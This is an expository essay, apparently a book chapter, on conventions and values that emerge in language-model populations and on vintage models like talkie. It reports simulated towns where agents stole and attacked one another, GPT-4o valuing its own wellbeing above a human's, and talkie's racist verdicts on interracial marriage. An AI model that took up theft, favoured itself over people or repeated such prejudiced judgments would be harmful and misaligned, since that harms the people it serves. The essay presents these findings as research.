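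In a hypothetical example, identical agents are split into groups of five. Each agent first picks a name, Q or M, by tossing a coin, and then everyone in the group uses whichever name was more popular. A group that starts with Q, Q, M, Q, M will settle on Q. The agents have the same abilities and goal, yet two groups will end up with different conventions half the time. The chance that ten groups all choose the same one is 1 in 512.

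A slight preference changes this, especially in large groups. If each agent has a 60% chance of starting with M, a group of five settles on M about 68% of the time, a group of 25 about 85% and a group of 101 about 98%. Separate large groups of such agents would therefore nearly always settle on M, but groups of agents with the opposite preference would settle on Q just as reliably.

### Language models in the naming game

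Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with language models, using the same payoffs. A typical group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each saw ten letters in a random order and chose one. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and its instructions mentioned one partner but not the group. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama.

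With all four models, each group of agents settled on a single letter, and with three of the models, groups did so within 15 rounds of play across the group. Groups of the same model sometimes chose different letters, but some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. When the list included the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start.

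Groups developed preferences that their members lacked individually. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third round, the figure was 56.3%. The cause was a bias in how agents responded to experience. An agent that had said M and then Q, and matched its partner neither time, chose M next in 85% of cases. When the names in its history were swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. Such asymmetries accumulated until groups usually settled on M, a result that testing one agent at a time would have missed.

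Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how several models choose after every possible history and used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, groups of a given model that reached agreement always chose the same word, but the word depended on the model. Given a choice between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same initial tendencies.

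Because they run the same model, large isolated groups can agree perfectly on a convention that would not attract a different model. An observer who saw only Llama groups might conclude that "his" was the natural choice for AI systems.

Group structure also affects whether agents converge on a single convention. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) placed agents in networks and had them choose names through local interactions. Most populations were down to three or fewer names within about 200 rounds, but only a minority reached a single name within 400. Human dialects can coexist for similar reasons.

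Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the agents were repeating what they had read. When they showed the instructions to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game in which it helps to repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the models' answers assumed a single partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed.

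The criticism weakens the claim that the agents came up with coordination by themselves, since they learned from the large amount people have written about it. It matters less for whether separate groups agree, because nothing in that writing favours Q over M.

The agents in the naming game may not have had a convention at all. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a norm requires shared expectations as well as matching behaviour. The agents did not know that a group existed, so they can hardly have expected anything of its members. They had a common habit of the kind that might develop into a norm.

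### How many dissenters it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held to a name. After a group had settled on one, they added agents that always said the other name. Experiments with people suggest that such dissenters need to make up about 25% of a group to change its convention. Among the AI groups, the share needed ranged from 2% for one Llama model to 67% for another. Overturning a name that the model favoured took more dissenters, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any.

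Newer models have not come closer to matching people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and could estimate the necessary share for seven. None of the seven fell within the human range, which the paper puts at 21% to 25%.

A convention may last because most alternatives are worse or because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. These explanations are easy to confuse in human history, but the experiments separate them. Q and M are equally good by design, yet some groups kept one of them even when a third or more of their members opposed it. The persistence of a human norm is therefore poor evidence that it suits people better than its alternatives.

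### Cooperation and crime in separate populations

Choosing between letters has no moral significance, so other researchers have let agents help or harm each other. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) used the Donor Game, in which agents decide how much of their resources to give to others, and tracked the results over several generations. Whether generosity became the norm depended on the model and on the strategies the first agents happened to try. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. Chance helped determine which norm emerged even though the norm, unlike the choice between Q and M, affected how well the agents did.

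The New York company Emergence AI built five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that differed only in the models running the agents. According to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), the towns had the same laws, but nothing forced agents to obey them. Agents had to earn credits to survive, and could steal from or attack one another.

| Model running the agents | Recorded crimes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
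| Claude | 0 | All ten after 15 days |
| Gemini | 683 | All ten after 15 days |
| GPT | 2 | None after 7 days |
| Grok | 183 | None after 4 days |
| All four together | 352 | Three after 15 days |

The GPT agents kept discussing how to cooperate and never earned enough to live on. The Claude agents voted on 58 proposals and cast 98% of their votes in favour. Order and survival did not go together, since the Gemini town had by far the most crime and all its agents survived.

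With one town for each model, we can't tell how much of this was luck. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran one simulated world ten times. Fifty agents with fixed personalities could contact one another freely and had no assigned goals. Of 37 measures of the resulting society and its members' behaviour, 32 were stable across the runs. Some pairs of agents formed lasting relationships in several runs, more often than chance would predict. Switching to certain other models produced societies with more connections. These results make it more likely that the towns differed partly because of their models, though whom agents talk to may be more predictable than whether they turn to crime.

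In the same study, giving an agent another agent's accumulated memories moved its behaviour about 60% of the way towards that agent's. Swapping their personality descriptions had a slightly smaller effect. Two copies of one system could therefore behave quite differently after working in different places, even with no further training.

Contact with other models can also change how an AI system behaves. Claude agents that had committed no crimes on their own took up theft and intimidation in the mixed town. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested mixtures of models from seven families in the naming game and found that the stronger model's convention took over even though both names were equally good, apparently because larger models stick more firmly to whichever name is most common in their memory.

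Agents can also pass on conventions that the recipients could not have invented. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents developed new languages that differed from group to group, and newcomers learned some of them, even newcomers that could not build such a language alone. When AI systems inherit conventions this way, those that share a norm can't be counted as independent cases, which is Galton's problem again.

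## The values of present-day models from different developers

Agreement between different companies' models is more informative about AI systems in general than agreement between copies of one model, which can all settle on a word that another company's model would avoid. The strongest evidence of agreement across companies comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and worked out which values each model's choices favoured. Five models came from American companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5). Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

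### How to compute a value profile

The dilemmas come from Reddit posts about work, money, study, relationships and ethics. The values come from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people one knows) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). For each dilemma, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten actions, one for each value. The researchers divided these twenty actions into five questions with four options each, without repeating a value within a question. This produced 15,000 questions across all the dilemmas.

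In one scenario, a parent asks for advice because an ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old son to play at a new girlfriend's house without consulting the parent. The model can advise the parent to insist on having a say, propose a meeting about their agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy himself, or remind the ex-partner of family traditions. The first option presumably stands for power and the last for tradition.

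A model's score for a value is the percentage of its choices that favored that value, minus the 10% expected from random choice. If a model picked the benevolent option in 16% of questions, its benevolence score would be +6. The ten scores make up the model's profile. Two profiles correlate at 1 if their scores rise and fall in exact proportion, at about 0 if they are unrelated, and at −1 if one reverses the other.

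### What a correlation of 0.99 can hide

Two of the ten language models tested had also written the options. Huang and colleagues checked four models and found that none systematically preferred either writer's options. More seriously, both writers may have made some values sound wiser than others. In the question about the ex-partner, most counsellors would suggest proposing a meeting rather than giving a lecture on family traditions. Models may therefore all choose the meeting because it is sensible advice, even if they differ in how much weight they give to tradition. Two experts matched options to the intended values with 91.3% accuracy, but an option can express a value clearly and still be poor advice.

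Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose two models answer two questions, each offering a benevolent option and a secure one. One model picks the benevolent option on the first question and the secure option on the second, and the other does the reverse. Their profiles are identical even though they gave different advice both times. Real models probably agree far more than this, but ten averages can't show how often they disagree about a particular dilemma.

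A correlation also ignores how strongly each party leans. Scores of +2, 0 and −2 correlate perfectly with scores of +10, 0 and −10. Huang and colleagues found this kind of difference between models and people. On average, both ranked the values in nearly the same order, but the models leaned more strongly.

The contrast with individual people is partly a matter of sample size. Each of the 47 participants answered about 107 questions, while most of the models answered 75,000 (the 15,000 questions in five different wordings). If someone's true share for a value is 10%, the typical error in measuring it from n choices is

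√(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

With n = 107 this is about 3 percentage points, and with n = 75,000 it is about 0.1. (The five wordings of a question are not really separate observations, but even 15,000 choices give an error of only about 0.2 points.)

Errors of 3 points matter because the scores themselves may not be much larger. Suppose two people have exactly the same values, and their true scores vary across the ten values with a standard deviation of 4 points, an invented but plausible figure. Measurement error would reduce the expected correlation between them from 1 to 4² / (4² + 3²) = 0.64. For two models with the same values, the correlation would stay above 0.99. Much of the gap between models and people could appear even if the people agreed completely. But error of this size is very unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79, so some participants must have had different priorities or answered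 carelessly. Participants gave the same answer only 69% of the time when a question was repeated with its options in a different order.

The correlation between the models' average profile and the average of the 47 people was also 0.99, which is the study's most revealing result. Averaging people removes their individual differences along with the measurement error. If each developer's training teaches a model what a typical person would advise, all ten models will have nearly the same profile, because each profile is an estimate of the same average. The participants were all born and living in the United States, and the dilemmas were in English. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that models often learn from Reddit, so some may have been trained on these posts and the replies to them.

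### Stated values and choices

Huang and colleagues also gave models and people a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how similar they are to each of forty described people. The models scored high on self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Most pairs of models correlated above 0.85, but Gemini averaged only 0.70 with the others, so the models agreed slightly less in their stated values than in their choices.

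Questionnaire answers predicted those choices poorly. Stated and enacted profiles correlated at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Small samples may explain some of the weakness in people, but not in models that answered tens of thousands of questions. The two tasks also differ, since someone may value adventure for themselves and still advise a stranger to keep a steady job. The models' weak correlation probably doesn't come from failing to recognise the values. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the option that expressed it, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time.

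In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit rather than options written for the study. In each, a user faced two courses of action, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each course, and the researchers grouped these values into four categories. They then measured how often each category won against each of the other three, and averaged the three rates. For example, a category that won 50%, 60% and 70% of its contests would have a winning rate of 60%.

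Benevolence and connection had the lowest winning rate for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini, and all three preferred exploration and growth to it. This supports the finding that rival models make similar choices, and again contradicts the questionnaire results, in which models rated benevolence highly. But people often ask strangers for relationship advice after something has gone wrong, so the low rate may partly reflect good advice to leave bad partners and friends. The study also compares the models with one another rather than with people.

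### Does agreement grow with capability?

If models share values because they copy an average person, their agreement might stop growing once the copying is good enough. If an attractor draws them, more capable models should be closer to it and so closer to one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that more capable models did have more similar preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs taken from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

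P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a vector, or long list of numbers, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar utilities, including across model families. The researchers hypothesize that overlapping pretraining data is the cause.

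Part of the rise in similarity may be a measurement effect. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, for instance by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, while the largest did so less than 1% of the time. Erratic answers lower the measured similarity between any two models. More capable models could therefore look more alike because they answer more consistently, even if their underlying preferences are no more similar.

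Some of the outcomes also concern "you", which refers to whichever model is reading. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If every model did the same, their measured utilities would match even though each model favoured itself. Agreement also doesn't make the shared preferences good. Using the same method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

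Studies disagree on whether models are growing more alike over time. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the range of human values, beyond any national group. Nine of twelve prominent closed models were closest to a group of respondents who strongly value stimulation, power and self-direction, a group that makes up only 10.5% of the respondents. But six of those nine models came from OpenAI, and two Claude models with the same version number were closest to different groups.

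These results need not contradict the 0.99 match between models and the human average, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured distance, which reflects the strength of a leaning as well as its direction, and their respondents came from many countries. The typical distance between two people was 0.527. The models' values also varied. Among the closed models alone, distances from the human average ranged from 0.536 for Doubao to 1.505 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some small open models were closer than Doubao.

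In the same study, the answers from GPT, Qwen and Llama became less scattered with each generation. Newer models were therefore more consistent with themselves, but not necessarily closer to other developers' models. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, moved Qwen almost directly toward the human average but moved early Llama models in a rather different direction.

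Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found the same split in how models write. They compared answers to 279 open-ended prompts on 25 measures. To see whether different models differ more than one model differs from itself, they calculated

N = (distance between random answers − distance between models) / (distance between random answers − distance within a model)

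Qiu and colleagues compared models' answers using a score, N, which is 1 if another model's answer is no further away than a second answer from the same model. On overall meaning, the average distance was 0.176 between models and 0.101 within one model, against a baseline of 0.895, so N was about 0.91. On how answers open, N was only 0.12. Across releases from 2024 to 2026, a model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models' answers became less alike on 14 of 21. Earlier claims that models were growing more alike relied on the measure of overall meaning, which can overstate similarity. It gave one pair of answers a similarity of 0.852, but people rated the pair 2 out of 5. The study covered answers in general rather than values, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether values are converging.

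### Where the models part company

Differences are easier to find when a request forces a model to choose between two good things. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 such requests and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one, an internet company asks whether it should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

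For each request, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it, and then scored every model's answer. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores, using the larger of the figures for the two competing values. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and six score 2. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models were widely spread on more than 70,000, nearly a quarter of all requests.

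Some of the differences were between companies. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 emotional depth. But models from the same company also often disagreed, despite being trained on the same written principles. The models did agree in some cases, and all twelve refused more often when a request raised a risk of child grooming.

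These proportions don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that would create conflict and rewrote many so that the user already favoured one side. In a blog post of the same title, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) add that their list of values came from conversations with Claude and that Claude models did most of the judging. Still, the results are consistent with Huang's nearly identical profiles, because two models can favour fairness equally often over thousands of questions and disagree about what a particular company should charge. The models in this test also wrote their own answers, whereas Huang's had to choose one of four.

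The choice of starting model accounts for some of the differences. A developer usually makes a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it further on pairs of answers labelled with people's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about *agency*, such as "freedom" and "success", and those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about *communion*, such as "love" and "friends".

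Both groups ranked words about communion highly, but only the Llama group ranked words about agency highly too. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma group had on average five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama group had 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took around 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. Two existing reward models built on Llama and Gemma still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used an unusual method that may preserve such differences.

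The researchers traced the leanings to the original models, before post-training. Llama was more likely than Gemma to answer "freedom", and Gemma was more likely to answer "love". Pretraining can therefore make models differ as well as make them alike, perhaps because developers select and mix their texts differently. The gap between the two words also tended to widen as the models got larger, up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which counts against the view that greater capability removes such differences.

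### One model, several profiles

Even a single company's models express different values. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in twenty languages. For each conversation, a Claude model recorded which of 339 values Claude had expressed. The researchers looked for values that tended to occur together and summarised them in four scales: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution.

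On a scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 toward deference by 0.14. If positions on the scale follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Opus conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. Some users had remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges its answers more than other models.

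The values Claude expressed also varied with language. It showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, even after the researchers allowed for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Someone who asked in Hindi for an opinion of a business plan might be more encouraged by the answer than someone who asked in Russian. Anthropic does not yet know why, but it suggests that some languages have less training data or a different mix of texts, and that Claude may be following each language's norms of conversation. In Huang's questionnaire, by contrast, every model gave nearly the same answers in English and Chinese, with correlations of at least 0.954.

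The Decoder points out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after those adjustments, and that Sonnet 4.6, which labelled the values, was one of the three models under study. The differences between models could partly reflect how Sonnet labelled each model's values, although they do match what users and staff had noticed.

A model's values may also depend on the job it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested models in different deployment contexts and found that their ranking of fifty outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the rate at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. Changing the context had far more effect than rewording a question or reordering its options. Two companies' models could therefore agree in a laboratory test and differ in deployment, or the reverse.

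### Why rival models agree

Some of the clearest evidence about why models agree comes from questions unrelated to values. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name a tree, a tool, a flower and so on, in one word. These questions have no single correct answer, yet 95% of the answers for trees were "oak" and 95% for tools were "hammer". When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of 20 categories that psychologists had also tested on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

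No fact about trees makes "oak" the right answer, so only shared influences or shared design can explain the agreement. If such influences can lead rival models to name the same tree, they could also lead them to recommend the same value. But they evidently affect some answers less than others. When Parikh asked for a virtue, the most common answer was "honesty", at only 23%.

The most obvious shared influence is text from the web. Models learn from much of the same writing, including the same arguments about right and wrong and the same advice to strangers. But Parikh found that the models' favourite answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories, so something in training must select from what the text makes available. For example, "potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", but "carrot" was the models' favourite vegetable by a huge margin.

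Models also learn from one another. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on answers that another model wrote. The new model can pick up the older one's priorities without its developer choosing them. This can also happen by accident, because the web contains more and more text written by earlier models. Companies seldom publish full details of where their training answers came from, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement between American and Chinese models results from such training.

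Much of the agreement between models probably comes from similar post-training, because raters at different companies tend to prefer polite, balanced answers that show concern for the user. Parikh compared released versions of three open models from each stage of training and found that training on example answers moved the models furthest toward the common choices, while later stages changed little. Qiu and colleagues found that models also acquire their distinctive writing styles in that stage, so the same kind of training can make models' answers more similar in content while making their styles more different.

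Similar commercial aims underlie the similar training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls for Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". OpenAI's published principles instruct its models to assume good intentions and stay within safety limits. Few companies could sell schools, banks and the general public an assistant with the opposite aims. Mackie's explanation of moral codes applies quite well here, since these systems do similar work for similar customers. A system built to command troops or win a market might show other priorities, even if it had been trained on the same text.

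### How many independent models are there?

With so many shared causes, ten models provide much less evidence than ten separate inventions would. The effective-number formula, which discounts a group for the correlation r between its members' errors, gives a rough estimate of how much less. Huang's 0.99 is not a suitable value for r, because it measures agreement rather than shared error; using it would reduce the ten models to an effective 1.01. Measuring shared error requires a task whose answers can be checked against an outside standard.

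In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), models and human experts compared replies to hateful posts and chose the better one, a task that at least involves values. The study measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. One model, OLMo 2 32B, averaged 0.39 with eleven other models but only 0.11 with the experts. The models evidently shared some standard that the experts did not. If we treat 0.39 as a stand-in for r, ten models count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. Kohli's correlation between models' errors about pairs of sentences also happened to be 0.39.

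Choosing models from different companies may not raise the effective number of independent models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to its hypothesis, the errors of a judge from Google's Gemma family resembled those of the larger of two Alibaba Qwen models more than the two Qwen models' errors resembled each other. Across the study's arrangements of models, a measure of shared error ranged from 0.34 to 0.65. At those levels, ten models would count as between 2.5 and 1.5 independent ones. None of these figures measures shared error about values directly, and experts on hate speech are not an authority on right and wrong. But it would be surprising if models that share so many mistakes about facts had reached their values independently.

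The remaining differences between Llama and Gemma are more significant because the two models were trained on much of the same kind of text, and Christian and colleagues then trained them on the same human preferences. If there were a position on freedom and love that capable learners tend to reach, both models had every opportunity to reach it. They ended up closer than they began, but mainly because they learned from the same people.

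## Language models trained only on texts from the past

The chat models that give such similar advice on everyday dilemmas have all learned from the web, either directly or from answers that other models generated. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ask how much of what people know about language models is really about web text. One way to find out is to train a *vintage language model*, using only text from before a chosen date. Such models are the closest existing thing to AI systems developed in separate cultures.

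A model trained only on old texts is not fully independent of a modern one, because the people who wrote the web had read many of the same old books or learned from people who had. Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that independent systems would converge on the same values. Differences are more informative because shared sources tend to produce agreement, which is also why Galton's problem weakens evidence of difference less.

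### talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues released their model, talkie, in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Any difference between the two models should come from their training text, apart from some random variation in training.

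The twins performed similarly on tests of language and numeracy. talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from differences in subject matter and from scanning errors. In their experiments, a model trained on machine-read pages learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same pages typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70%.

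Both bodies of text contain arithmetic, so the twins had a common source for it. Their similar numeracy scores therefore don't show that two cultures independently agree about mathematics. Similar scores also don't imply similar answers, because two models that each get half the questions right could be right about opposite halves.

Programming is a better test because Python did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few short programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than modern ones, and their only successes were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It solved the problem by copying the program and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

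### Leaks from later years

Some later information still got into talkie's training data, because libraries misdate documents and editors add new introductions and footnotes to old books. An earlier, smaller version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed in the 1930s. The released version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

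Researchers check whether later text leaked into a model's training data by measuring surprisal, which is higher for text the model rates as less likely. If the model gave the next piece of text a probability p, its surprisal is log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives three. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It was higher for events after 1930 than for earlier ones, especially for those of the 1950s and 1960s, so most later history is probably missing from talkie's training text. Whatever later text did leak in may have included later attitudes, which would make talkie's values look more modern than its sources.

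Modern influence can also enter through post-training. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had one Claude model score its answers and another hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour, and the smaller version answered in the list format of web articles afterwards.

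Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a training cutoff of 1913. In its post-training examples, every answer uses only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude wrote the first thousand questions and a language model chose which examples to keep, so modern preferences could still affect the selection.

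### Twelve moral questions

The most direct moral comparison comes from Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*. They wanted to know whether talking to talkie would change people's picture of the past, and they asked 240 participants to guess its moral verdicts or those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For this they needed both models' answers to the same twelve questions. The topics were:

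- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- the death penalty, hitting children who misbehave, and police permits for buying guns
- sex before marriage, marriage between people of different races, same-sex relations, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher

Each question was an unfinished sentence. One described a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for them both, and ended with the word "is". The model completed the sentence with a one-word judgment, then, in a separate step, gave a reason of at most twelve words. The researchers repeated this 25 times for each sentence, with some randomness in the choice of words, and gave priority to the side the model took most often.

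The two models gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve questions. talkie answered that the death penalty for murder is justifiable because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime. It also said that hitting a child who misbehaves is justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse", and that marriage between people of different races is unsuccessful because racial differences are hostile to harmony.

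These reasons appeal to aims that most people today share, such as a happy marriage and a well-behaved child. If talkie really based its verdicts on them, much of the disagreement would be about facts, such as whether hitting children improves their behaviour, and a realist like Boyd would expect better information to reduce it. But the model produced each reason after its verdict was fixed, so the reasons may be no more than plausible justifications.

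Some participants found that talkie endorsed equality in general but not in its judgments about particular groups. The 60-society study of moral rules allowed for the same pattern, in which people share a principle but differ on whom it applies to.

### Why ten out of twelve overstates the difference

Yakura and colleagues describe their questions as a sample of contested positions, not of moral topics in general. Eight came from Gallup polls first run between the 1930s and 1960s. The other four came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and the researchers favoured those on which opinion had changed most since the first survey. Questions on which people have consistently agreed, such as whether parents should feed their children, would not have been chosen.

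Testing only contested questions can make two models seem to disagree far more than they do overall. Suppose two models disagree on 40 of 400 questions, and all 40 are among the 50 most contested. If 12 questions were drawn at random from those 50, the models would disagree on an average of 9.6 of them (12 × 40/50), although they agree on 90% of the full list.

The method also forced the models to take sides. In 94 of its first 300 answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a position, so the researchers restricted it to two options. With this restriction, a model that would otherwise answer that an issue is too complicated for one word looks as opposed to talkie as a model that firmly takes the other side. Repeated answers on euthanasia and on hitting children fell on both sides, which a single verdict doesn't show.

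The comparison also can't show that the difference comes from the texts, because GPT-5.5 is a far more capable model and OpenAI trained it to be a helpful and inoffensive assistant. Yakura and colleagues say the version of talkie that gave the verdicts had no instruction tuning, so it probably had no such training. They point out that the modern twin would allow a closer comparison, since it matches talkie in size and design. If the twin also disagreed with talkie on most of the questions, the texts would be the likely cause. If it agreed with talkie instead, the cause might be GPT-5.5's post-training.

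Old opinion polls provide limited evidence that talkie's verdicts reflect the opinions of its period. Its verdicts matched majority opinion in the earliest available poll on five of the eight Gallup questions. Tossing a coin for each question would produce at least five matches 36% of the time. Yakura and colleagues exclude abortion as not strictly comparable, because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case, which leaves five matches out of seven. All of these polls were taken after talkie's cutoff, some of them decades later, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed.

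The printed record is a poor sample of what people thought. Yakura and colleagues note that it over-represents people who could write, publish and have their work preserved. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports that an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found racist and sexist output from talkie and serious distortions in its picture of the past. A labourer or a housewife in 1930 might have disagreed with talkie's output as strongly as a modern reader does.

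### Trying to rediscover modern physics

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing for general AI by training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. If the model succeeded, that would be strong evidence that separate minds converge in physics.

A model trained on modern text can't be tested this way, because its training data includes the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a modern model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of theories and asked which theory in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the real names and 48% when the researchers disguised them, where guessing would average 50%. The exception was relativity, on which it scored 100% with or without the real names, because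 the formula is recognisable under any name. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because real names also helped on the two pairs that the researchers had constructed as controls.

The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described experiments that the physics of the time could not explain. One was the *photoelectric effect*, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were simply a wave, a bright enough red lamp should eventually do this as well as a blue one. With many metals it never does. Einstein's explanation in 1905 was that light arrives in packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency f, so that an escaping electron has at most the energy

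E = hf − W

where h is a constant and W is the energy needed to leave the metal. For sodium W is about 2.3 units (electronvolts). A packet of blue light carries about 2.8, which leaves 0.5 for the electron. A packet of red light carries about 1.8, which is too little, however many packets arrive.

According to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026), which relays a report in Nature, Hla's model once answered that the light breaks up into many separate pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea, but Newton had already argued that light consists of particles, and books from before 1900 often discuss his theory. Einstein's new step was to connect the energy of each packet of light with its frequency, which the reported answer does not do. In most cases the model failed, writing fluently in the language of physics but mainly imitating its sources.

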